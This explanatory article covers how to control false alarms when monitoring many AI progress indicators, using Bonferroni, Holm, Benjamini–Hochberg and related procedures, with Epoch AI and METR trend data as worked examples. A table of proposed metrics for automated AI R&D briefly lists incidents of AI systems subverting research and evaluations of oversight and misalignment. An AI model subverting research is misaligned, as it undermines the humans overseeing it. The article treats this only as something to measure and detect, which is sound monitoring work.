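# Controlling false alarms when many AI indicators are monitored at once: Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and online false discovery rate methods

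## What an AI indicator dashboard measures and tests

Each statistical test has a small chance of detecting an effect where there is only noise, so someone who runs enough tests is close to certain to get some false positives. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it affects AI dashboards, the web pages and internal tools that organisations use to track many quantities at once, such as the computing power of chips sold, the best score on a benchmark, and the share of firms that use AI. Each quantity tracked over time is an *indicator series*, and each date on which analysts refresh and test the series is an *update*. The analysts are looking for a *trend break*, a real and lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. When they declare one, they raise an *alarm*, which statisticians call a discovery or a rejection.

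Two branches of statistics deal with this situation. Change detection, the study of how to detect quickly that a process has shifted, grew out of industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s (Halme and Koivunen 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). Multiple hypothesis testing deals with the errors that accumulate when many tests run in parallel. The false discovery rate, the dominant error rate in the recent literature, goes back to a 1995 paper by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. A dashboard needs both branches because it tracks many series and keeps updating them.

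### A public dashboard

One example of an AI indicator dashboard is *Trends in AI*, a page that the research institute Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026. It opens with six headline figures.

| Headline series | Rate or level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | (linear) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | 9 months |
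| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre | about 2 years | |
| Largest known AI data centre | equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips | |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Globaia, which runs another dashboard on Epoch's data, explains that the scale is arbitrary because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

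Several of these series have already changed pace. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing power grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the 49% average describes few individual quarters well. An Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. It also noted a similar 40% acceleration, dated to October 2024, in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The 14-point rate on the trends page starts from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the date of even a large and well-documented break depends on how analysts divide the data.

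Epoch AI checked past data on four capability metrics for acceleration and found it in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which Epoch built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, but Epoch cautioned that with only one year of data from before reasoning models, the test had little power to detect a break. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses "breakpoint fits" to conclude that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. A breakpoint fit places a kink in the trend line wherever it improves the fit most. Any noisy series has a best-placed kink, so the fit needs a separate check that the kink is real.

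### Metrics for automated AI research, and who wants early detection

Epoch's page mostly tracks inputs and capabilities from outside the laboratories. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and development inside the laboratories.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on research tasks; trials of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams; red-team tests of oversight systems; misalignment evaluations; gains in compute efficiency |
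| Survey | staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | how researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents of AI systems subverting research |
| Organisational | researcher headcount and performance; distribution of compute; capital share of R&D spending; lists of actions AI systems may take |

One indicator, capital share, is the percentage of all R&D spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI systems replace paid researchers, but it also rises when a company buys a bigger training run or when chip prices go up. A real break in the series may therefore have nothing to do with automation, and no statistical correction removes that kind of error. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag, so there may be much less time to intervene once a worrying trend appears.

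In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reporting to governments and third-party auditors. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The reporting is meant partly to detect the onset of a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. They suggest tracking the extent of automation, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

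Some changes in an indicator are large enough to see without a statistical test. The same authors cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its R&D work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Tests are more useful earlier, when a new trend is still hard to tell from random variation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, also call for systems that follow several leading indicators in real time and "can detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends". Language models drafted most of the text, under human direction and review. The researchers are wary of treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, since thresholds are hard to specify in advance and past milestones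 went by without much change in policy. They still want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

Neither Epoch AI's trends page nor the two papers led by Alan Chan contain a rule for when a new data point counts as a break that should trigger an alarm, or a correction for testing many series. The March paper comes closest, with a remark that a simultaneous rise in AI use for high-stakes decisions and in defects of AI-generated work "could raise significant concerns", but it gives no numbers for either rise. In a note to the September paper, Chan and colleagues leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. RAND's 50% trigger is a fixed level that does not account for measurement noise.

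### From a chart to a test

Turning a chart into a test takes four steps. The analyst begins with a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the old trend continues. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, such as chip sales, that means a straight line on a logarithmic scale; for the ECI it means a straight line on the ordinary one. Next comes the deviation, in units of normal noise:

z = (new reading − value on the old trend) ÷ standard deviation of the noise

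The standard deviation is the typical size of the random scatter around the line. Third, the analyst converts z into a *p-value*, the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one seen if the old trend still holds. Finally, the analyst compares the p-value with a *test level*, a threshold chosen beforehand, and raises an alarm if the p-value is lower.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each model's index score. For OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.67, it runs from 140.92 to 143.72. If the errors are roughly normal (bell-shaped), the intervals for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 imply standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.5 points, with an average of about 1.2. That is about as much as the frontier gains in a month at 14 points a year. As a rough example, suppose the old trend puts this month's frontier at 170 and the new reading is 173. The 3-point deviation is 2.5 standard deviations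 (z = 2.5). A normal distribution produces a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time, so the analyst raises an alarm at a test level of 5% but not at 1%. This example makes the data look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the real frontier moves in steps when a model sets a record, and a record score is more likely than most to contain a lucky error.

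The p-value of 1.2% is calculated assuming that the old trend still holds, so it is not the probability that the trend holds. The probability of a break, given the alarm, also depends on how often breaks happen.

A *false alarm* is an alarm on a series that has not changed. For a single test, its probability when the old trend holds is the test level. A *miss* is the absence of an alarm on a series that has changed, and its probability depends on the size of the change. If growth on the index doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, with the same noise of 1.2 points, the series is about one standard deviation above the old trend line after one month. A test at the 5% level then has a 16% chance of detecting the change, rising to 49% on the second month's reading and 83% on the third's. For a given stream of data and kind of test, reducing false alarms always increases misses. Moving to the 1%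 level, for example, lowers the three chances of detection to 5%, 26% and 63%.

### Error rates for many tests

An analyst monitoring many series has to decide which summary of the errors matters. For example, one update might cover 40 series, nine of which are later found to have had broken trends at the time.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend holds | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Trend has broken | 7 | 2 | 9 |
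| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Ten alarms went out, and three were false. If V is the number of false alarms and R is the total number of alarms, then V = 3 and R = 10. Three common error rates are based on these counts, and each is an average over many hypothetical runs of the same monitoring.

- The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability that V is at least one. This update counts as a failure, and would count as the same failure with one false alarm or with thirty.
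- The *per-family error rate* (PFER) is the expected value of V. This update contributes 3.
- The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of V ÷ R, counted as zero when there are no alarms. This update contributes 0.3.

The three measures differ when averaged over several updates. Suppose the first update, with three false alarms out of ten, is followed by three more: one with two correct alarms, one with no alarms, and one with a single false alarm. Two of the four updates contain a false alarm, so the observed family-wise rate is 50%. There are four false alarms in four updates, so the per-family rate is 1. The shares of alarms that are false are 0.3, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.325. The single false alarm in the last update raises that mean more than the three in the first, because it was the only alarm that month.

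The FDR can never exceed the FWER, because in any update V ÷ R is at most 1 and is zero unless there is a false alarm. The FWER can never exceed the PFER, because an update with at least one false alarm counts once towards the FWER and once or more towards the PFER. If no trend has broken, every alarm is false, V ÷ R is either 0 or 1, and the FDR equals the FWER. The FDR can be lower than the FWER only when some trends have broken. Which rate a body that issues warnings should control depends on how much a false warning would harm it.

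Change detection adds two measures of time, which none of these rates includes. The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. A single series with independent noise, tested every month at the 5% level, has an ARL of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 months. The *detection delay* is the time from a real trend break to the alarm for it. For the index whose growth doubles, the monthly chances of 16%, 49% and 83% give an average delay of about 2.3 months.

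Delay can depend on when the break happens, because many detectors use past data. Halme and Koivunen therefore describe criteria that take the worst case over all possible break dates. The monthly test above uses only the latest reading, so its average delay is the same whenever the break comes. It is essentially the scheme that Walter Shewhart proposed for factories, which raises an alarm the first time a measurement falls outside limits set in advance. Halme and Koivunen point out that this scheme can be very slow to find small changes because it ignores earlier readings.

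How much a month of delay matters depends on what the series measures. In Chan and colleagues' simple model of an intelligence explosion, software quality takes 4.5 months to double once AI research is fully automated, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A delay of 2.3 months would last about half of the first doubling. The model leaves out bottlenecks from compute and data, and it relies on uncertain estimates of the returns to research effort. In two of the three research fields behind those estimates, the 90% interval includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating.

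### The running example

The rest of the analysis uses one artificial dashboard with 40 series, each tested once a month, which makes 480 tests a year. Forty is a modest number, since a regulator that collected the fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues from three companies would have 42 series. Each series has a known trend and normally distributed noise of known size, independent across months and series. The tests use a 5% level and are two-sided, because a sudden slowdown also matters, so a reading triggers an alarm when it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below the trend. After an alarm, the series stays on the dashboard and monthly testing continues.

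Even these favorable settings produce an average of 24 false alarms in a year when nothing changes. On a real dashboard, false alarms are more common than the nominal 5% because analysts must estimate the trend from the same noisy history and work with data that later change. Epoch, for example, refits its whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive, which according to Globaia can shift earlier scores by a few points.

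## Why many indicators produce false alarms

When every old trend continues, the dashboard's 40 tests produce an average of 2 false alarms per monthly update (40 × 0.05), or 24 a year. The chance that an update has no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. Only one or two of a year's twelve updates have none, and about one update in seven has four or more.

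Each of these tests works as designed, but the 5% limit applies to a single test, however many others the analyst runs. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* that if no trend ever breaks, a fixed test level makes at least one false alarm almost certain in a long sequence of tests, so the FDR comes close to 100%. In that case, the FDR on the running dashboard is already 87% after one update.

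### How many alarms are real

Now suppose that 4 of the 40 series break trend during the year, and that the test catches each break with probability 0.8, which is called the *power* of the test. For simplicity, each break affects only one of the year's 480 tests, as though the analyst fitted a new trend straight afterwards. The other 476 tests produce 476 × 0.05 = 23.8 false alarms, and the 4 breaks produce 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 true ones, so 88% of the 27 alarms are false. The share is still about 85% if each broken series stays off its old trend for the rest of the year and the monthly tests eventually catch all four.

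The odds for a single alarm give the same result. The odds that a given test faces a break are 4 to 476, or 1 to 119, before the data come in. An alarm is 16 times as likely when there is a break as when there is none (0.8 against 0.05), so it raises the odds to 16 to 119, a probability of 12%. The alarm makes a break about 14 times as probable as before, but breaks are so rare that noise is still the most likely explanation.

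The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare breaks are and how powerful the test is. The 16% in the first column is the chance of detecting, after one month, that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index has doubled.

| Breaks per year | 16% power | 50% power | 80% power | 100% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 4 | 97% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| 12 | 92% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
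| 40 | 77% | 52% | 41% | 35% |

With 4 breaks a year, 86% of alarms are false even if the test detects every break, because the other 476 tests also produce alarms. More frequent breaks would reduce that share more than a more sensitive test would. At 80% power, 28 of the 40 series would have to break every year for true alarms to be as common as false ones.

How often AI trends break is uncertain. Epoch AI checked past data and found acceleration in three of four capability metrics over roughly three years. At that rate, a dashboard of 40 series would have about 10 breaks a year, and about 75% of alarms would be false at 80% power. The true rate is probably lower, since Epoch chose metrics in which people already suspected a change. Outside AI, *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) puts the proportion of real anomalies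 in monitoring data at typically less than 1%. The 4 breaks in 480 tests come to 0.8%, which is within that range.

A stricter test level reduces both false and true alarms. A test that detects a break 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 59% of the time at the 1% level. At the 1% level, the year brings 4.8 false alarms and 2.4 true ones, so 67% of the alarms are false. Compared with the 5% level, this is four-fifths fewer false alarms and about a quarter fewer true ones.

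### Tests that the count leaves out

The figure of 480 is based on one test per series per month, against a trend and noise level that the analyst fixed in advance. In practice, people analyze the same data in several ways, and each analysis, recorded or not, adds another chance of a false alarm.

Testing the same series repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst suspects that a series has moved since January and each month tests the average of all the readings since then. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one reading, 14% after five and 19% after ten. It rises more slowly than it would if each test used separate data, because each average reuses the earlier readings, but it approaches 100% as the tests continue.

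The 19% false alarm rate also applies to an analyst who looks only once but tries ten windows, from the latest month up to the latest ten months. If nothing had changed in any of the 40 series, nearly 8 would on average show a "significant" deviation in at least one window, compared with 2 if the analyst had chosen a single window beforehand.

METR's task-length series illustrates how much the start date matters. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the doubling time from three start dates, on an older and a newer set of test tasks.

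| Models included | Older task set | Newer task set |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the earliest models, so the top right figure combines old and new measurements.) METR published all of these figures, so readers can see how much the choice matters. Someone who quotes only one can describe the same series as doubling every three months or every six and a half months. A later start date also leaves fewer data points, which makes the slope less certain. METR had already suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, only six data points supported the idea.

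The date of the break is uncertain too. In another post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong user randomly deleted 20% of the data points, refitted a line with one kink, and repeated this thousands of times. The middle half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023. Epoch AI dated the same break to October 2024, later than almost all of these estimates. A kinked line fit better than a straight one on a score that penalises extra parameters, so the evidence for some change is stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

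Many published trends depend on a choice of start date. The growth rates on Epoch AI's trends page, for example, have start dates ranging from 2020 to September 2024. Each date may have a good justification, but an analyst who picks the date after seeing the data is in effect searching over many possible tests, and an ordinary p-value does not account for that search.

Epoch AI's study of acceleration also shows how quickly the options for analysis multiply. It covered four metrics, prepared the data for each in four ways and fitted eight curves to each version, for a total of 128 fits. One version keeps only models that set a new record, for example, and another keeps only the main numbered releases of three companies. To avoid choosing whichever fit looked most dramatic, Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later data that the fit had not used, and it chose a six-month forecast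 as its main yardstick in advance. Its broad conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data, but it could not settle on a growth rate because several accelerating curves performed about equally well. Epoch described its method for ranking the curves as an approximation, not a formal statistical test.

Fitting a different curve can reverse the conclusion. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and puts its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The next major release, Claude Opus 4.6, did not show a slowdown. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it came out slightly above the existing trend line, though well within the margin of error.

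METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate.

Readers soon redrew the chart with other selections of models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to make one version with only public models and another with only Anthropic's Opus models, and concluded that a jump at the Mythos model plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace of progress had not changed. But thezvi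 thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Recent models are above the old trend in all these versions, but the versions differ in whether the growth rate changed and by how much, which is what a trend-break test is supposed to establish.

The two-sided test in the running example splits its 5% between high and low readings. An analyst who instead runs one 5% test for acceleration and another for slowdown doubles the false alarms, to 4 per update and 48 per year. The same happens if the analyst looks at the chart first and then tests only the direction in which the line has moved. Rebjock and colleagues point out that a one-sided test makes sense when only one direction matters, as when engineers watch a computing service for overload. But people who follow AI care about both directions. For example, in the same month that METR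 reported acceleration, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI systems complete inside OpenAI were lengthening much more slowly than forecasts implied.

Reporting only the most striking result can make chance variation look like a real change. Suppose an analyst runs 40 tests at each update and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If nothing has changed, that p-value is below 1.7% in half of all updates. The most extreme of a year's 480 readings typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations from its trend, with a p-value of about 0.14%. A reader who sees only that reading would take it for a 1-in-700 coincidence, even though a year of monitoring usually produces one about that extreme by chance.

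Readers and publishers both select which results get attention, which can hide how many were tested. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists ten items, chosen by page views, from 36 short data studies and 37 commentaries. The ranking gives no reason to doubt any of them, but someone who sees only the ten cannot tell how many trends Epoch examined. Confidentiality can also hide the number of tests. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many comparisons pointed the other way.

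### When indicators move together

So far the 40 series have had independent noise, but AI indicators often share noise. We can see the effect by comparing the original dashboard with an artificial one made of 4 blocks of 10 identical series. If one series in a block raises an alarm, so do the other nine. Nothing has really changed on either dashboard.

| Per update, at the 5% level | 40 independent series | 4 blocks of 10 identical series |
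|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 87% | 18.5% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 50,000 | 18.5% |

The expected number of false alarms is the same because each series still has a 5% chance of one. The chance of any false alarm falls to 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% because there are now only four separate chances. The dashboard with blocks has no false alarms in about ten months of the year and ten or more in each of the other two. It never has exactly 2, since the only possible totals are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the series in a block are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the chance of any false alarm is between 18.5% and 87%.

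When series are correlated in blocks, noise produces ten or more simultaneous alarms about twice a year. An analyst who believes the series are independent will calculate that this happens only about once in 50,000 updates, and will reasonably conclude that something real has happened.

Suppose that two instruments measure the same quantity with independent noise, and both raise an alarm. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a break by 16, so together they raise the earlier odds of 1 to 119 to 256 to 119, a probability of 68%. If the second instrument has the same noise as the first, its alarm adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 12%, the same as after one alarm.

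Several features of AI data create this kind of copying.

- **Shared releases.** A single model can set records on many benchmarks in the same week. Todd considered whether Anthropic's Mythos model marked an acceleration by looking at benchmarks, company revenue, researchers' reports of their own productivity and the price of computing power. He thought the benchmark gain might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. In either case many benchmark series would jump together without any lasting change in their growth rates.
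- **Shared test questions.** METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover the whole range from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the mix of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. When METR changed the task set in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Any indicators built on those tasks would have shifted at the same update.
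- **Shared data.** Todd compared an outside estimate of Mythos's score on the Epoch index, which was on trend, with Anthropic's own index, which showed six months of progress in two. A reader replied that both used the same data from Anthropic, and that the outside estimate had only converted it to Epoch's scale.
- **Overlapping definitions.** According to nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024, the acceleration of the industry frontier in 2024 was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then set most of the records. A dashboard with one series for the industry and one for OpenAI would have counted nearly the same change twice. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025.
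- **Records that persist.** A series of best scores keeps the same value until another model beats it. If a record contains a lucky error, that error is still there at the next update and can trigger another alarm, so false alarms can cluster in time as well as across series.

Statisticians found the same instability in genetics, where researchers test thousands of related genes at once. *A New Step-down Procedure for Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Under Dependence* (2015) cites earlier work in which strong correlation made the number of false discoveries so variable that standard procedures became unreliable. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, correlation also makes the proportion of false discoveries vary more, and its simulations show the same effect in some cases where those conditions fail. This variability is a separate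 issue from whether the standard corrections still keep error rates at their stated levels under correlation.

Correlated tests do not always produce clusters of false alarms. Clarke and Hall (2009), in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, studied tests in which neighbouring results share part of their noise. When the number of tests is very large, the threshold for an alarm is very high. If extreme values are also rare enough, as with normal noise, a test crosses the threshold only when many small disturbances happen to push in the same direction. The next test has slightly different disturbances, so it rarely crosses the threshold too, and false alarms are scattered almost as if the tests were independent. This result fails when a single disturbance can be large enough to push several tests over the threshold at once.

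Forty series tested at the 5% level are far from that setting. The threshold is only 1.96 standard deviations, and one release or one change of test questions can move a whole group of indicators past it. An analyst who knows which indicators share the same noise can treat ten alarms from one group as a single alarm. On the artificial dashboard, that means counting 4 tests per update instead of 40.

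## Correcting a single update: Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

An analyst who cannot merge related indicators into one can instead make each test stricter. Four standard procedures do this. Each takes the p-values from one update and returns a list of alarms. They differ in which error rate they limit and in what they assume about how the series move together.

Suppose one month's update of the 40 series gives nine p-values below 5%: 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0021, 0.0046, 0.0060, 0.013, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.047. Without a correction, the analyst raises nine alarms, although noise alone would produce about two.

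### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 40 tests and a 5% error rate, each test uses a level of 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, so a reading must lie at least 3.23 standard deviations from its trend to raise an alarm, instead of 1.96. Only the p-values 0.0004 and 0.0011 are below this level, so the analyst raises two alarms.

The guarantee follows from the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A series still on its old trend has at most a 0.00125 chance of a false alarm, and 40 such chances add up to 5%, so the FWER is at most 5%. The sum is also the expected number of false alarms, so the PFER is at most 5% too. If only 31 of the 40 trends still hold, both limits fall to 3.9%.

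This argument works however the series are related. But strong positive dependence pushes the actual error rate far below the stated one, as Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing*. On the artificial dashboard with 4 blocks of 10 identical series, there are only four separate chances for a false alarm, so Bonferroni's FWER is 0.5%. An analyst who knew about the blocks could test each series at 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 instead of 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. Knowing that the series are independent helps much less, since the exact level for 40 independent tests is 0.00128.

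The number of tests must include every test that could have raised an alarm. An analyst who tries ten time windows on each of 40 series must divide the significance level by 400 under Bonferroni, even if the report mentions only one window per series.

Holm's procedure relaxes the level after each alarm:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 40.
2. If it is at or below that level, raise an alarm and compare the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 39, then the next with 0.05 ÷ 38, and so on.
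3. Stop at the first p-value above its level.

In the example, 0.0004 and 0.0011 pass, but 0.0021 is above 0.05 ÷ 38 = 0.00132, so Holm also gives two alarms.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose N of the old trends still hold. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all N of their p-values are above 0.05 ÷ N. Until a first false alarm occurs, all N series are still on the list, so the list has at least N entries and the level is at most 0.05 ÷ N. So if all N p-values are above 0.05 ÷ N, no false alarm can occur.

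Holm therefore limits the FWER to 5% under any dependence, as Bonferroni does, and it never raises fewer alarms. It gains little over Bonferroni when few trends break, because its significance level would reach 0.0021 only after 17 earlier alarms.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the FDR, which is a weaker promise than limiting the FWER. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that a false rejection does less harm when it comes with many correct ones. Their procedure has three steps:

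1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × 0.05 ÷ 40.
3. Raise alarms for that p-value and every smaller one.

The level therefore rises in equal steps, from 0.00125 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The table shows the levels for the nine smallest p-values, and those for the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY), a stricter version of BH explained below. The last column gives the estimated share of alarms that would be false if the analyst set the test level at that row's p-value.

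| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00029 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 | 0.00058 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 | 0.00088 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 | 0.00117 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 | 0.00146 | 4.8% |
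| 6 | 0.013 | 0.00125 | 0.00143 | 0.00750 | 0.00175 | 8.7% |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.00125 | 0.00147 | 0.00875 | 0.00205 | 12% |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.00125 | 0.00152 | 0.01000 | 0.00234 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.047 | 0.00125 | 0.00156 | 0.01125 | 0.00263 | 21% |
| **Alarms** | | **2** | **2** | **5** | **0** | |

The fifth p-value, 0.0060, is the last one at or below its BH level, and no later rank qualifies because the other 31 p-values are all above 0.05. BH therefore gives five alarms. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0055, it would have exceeded its own level of 0.00500 but still raised an alarm. BH raises alarms for every rank up to the last one that passes, whereas Holm stops at the first that fails.

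The last column explains the three extra alarms. At a test level of 0.0060, 40 tests produce at most 40 × 0.0060 = 0.24 false alarms on average. The analyst has five alarms at that level, so the estimated share of false ones is 0.24 ÷ 5 = 4.8%. At 0.013 there are six alarms and up to 0.52 expected false ones, or 8.7%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure always picks the level that gives the most alarms while keeping this estimate within the limit. Bonferroni instead limits the expected number of false alarms to 0.05, however many alarms there are. The p-value of 0.0021 fails under Bonferroni but passes under BH because of the other small p-values.

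The estimate uses the observed number of alarms, so a separate argument is needed to show that the FDR stays below 5%. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) includes a proof with a simple core. Take a series that is still on its old trend, and suppose the update has r alarms in total. With r alarms, the BH level is r × 0.05 ÷ 40, so the chance of a false alarm on this series is proportional to r. But one false alarm among r adds only 1 ÷ r to the false share. The two effects cancel, so the series adds 0.05 ÷ 40 to the FDR whatever the value of r. If 31 trends still hold, the FDR is 31 × 0.05 ÷ 40, or 3.9%. The cancellation is exact when each unchanged series is independent of all the others, because their readings then determine r without affecting the chance that this series crosses the level.

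The gain from using BH depends on how many effects are real. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Nine of its 15 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Three remained significant under Bonferroni, but the reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095, did not. Four remained significant under BH, including the reduction in deaths. In Hemerik's analysis of house prices in Ames, Iowa, where many features of a house affect its price, 10 of 31 features were significant under Holm and 17 under BH.

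Analysts must choose the limit before they see the data. Hemerik warns that choosing it after looking at the p-values can invalidate the guarantee. With a limit of 10%, the p-value of 0.013 would also have raised an alarm, but an analyst who relaxed the limit afterwards to include that series could no longer claim an FDR of 10%.

### Series that move together

AI indicators are rarely independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH also controls the false discovery rate under a condition called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), a paper that discusses brain imaging, explains that under PRDS a small p-value on an unchanged series must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely.

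The formal version uses *increasing sets*. A set of p-value lists is increasing if raising any of the values in one of its lists always gives another list in the set. PRDS requires that the probability of the p-values falling in an increasing set, given that an unchanged series' p-value is at most x, never decreases as x grows. This must hold for every increasing set and every unchanged series.

Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that one-sided tests on normally distributed readings meet the condition if no unchanged series is negatively correlated with any other series. For example, if an analyst tests ten benchmarks for acceleration only, and a single model release pushes them all up together, BH still keeps the FDR at or below 5%. Benjamini and Yekutieli's result does not automatically cover the two-sided tests in the running example, but Hemerik reports that BH often controls the FDR in practice,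 especially with two-sided p-values.

The guarantee does not limit how many false alarms arrive at once. When nothing has changed on the dashboard with 4 blocks of 10 identical series, BH gives at least one false alarm in 5% of updates, as it does with 40 independent series. But with the identical series, each of those updates has at least ten false alarms, so the average number of false alarms is about ten times as high.

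PRDS can fail when series move in opposite directions. For example, if one company's share of all AI chips rises, the combined share of the others must fall, so tests for a rising share are negatively related. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite earlier work in which the error rate for two negatively correlated normal tests exceeded its limit, but only very slightly at the usual levels.

The BY procedure controls the FDR however the tests depend on each other. It runs BH with the error rate divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 40 tests the sum is 4.28, so the analyst runs BH at 1.17% to guarantee an FDR of at most 5%.

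The sum comes from BH's levels, which divide the p-values up to 0.05 into 40 bands of width 0.05 ÷ 40. A p-value in the first band can raise an alarm on its own, so it can add up to 1 to the false share. A p-value in the second band raises an alarm only if there are at least two alarms in total, so it adds at most 1/2, and one in the k-th band adds at most 1/k. If an unchanged series has evenly spread p-values, as in the running example, its chance of landing in each band is at most 0.05 ÷ 40, so on average it adds at most 0.05 ÷ 40 times the sum. Dependence between the series can change how many alarms there are when a p-value lands in a given band, but it cannot raise the average contribution above this limit.

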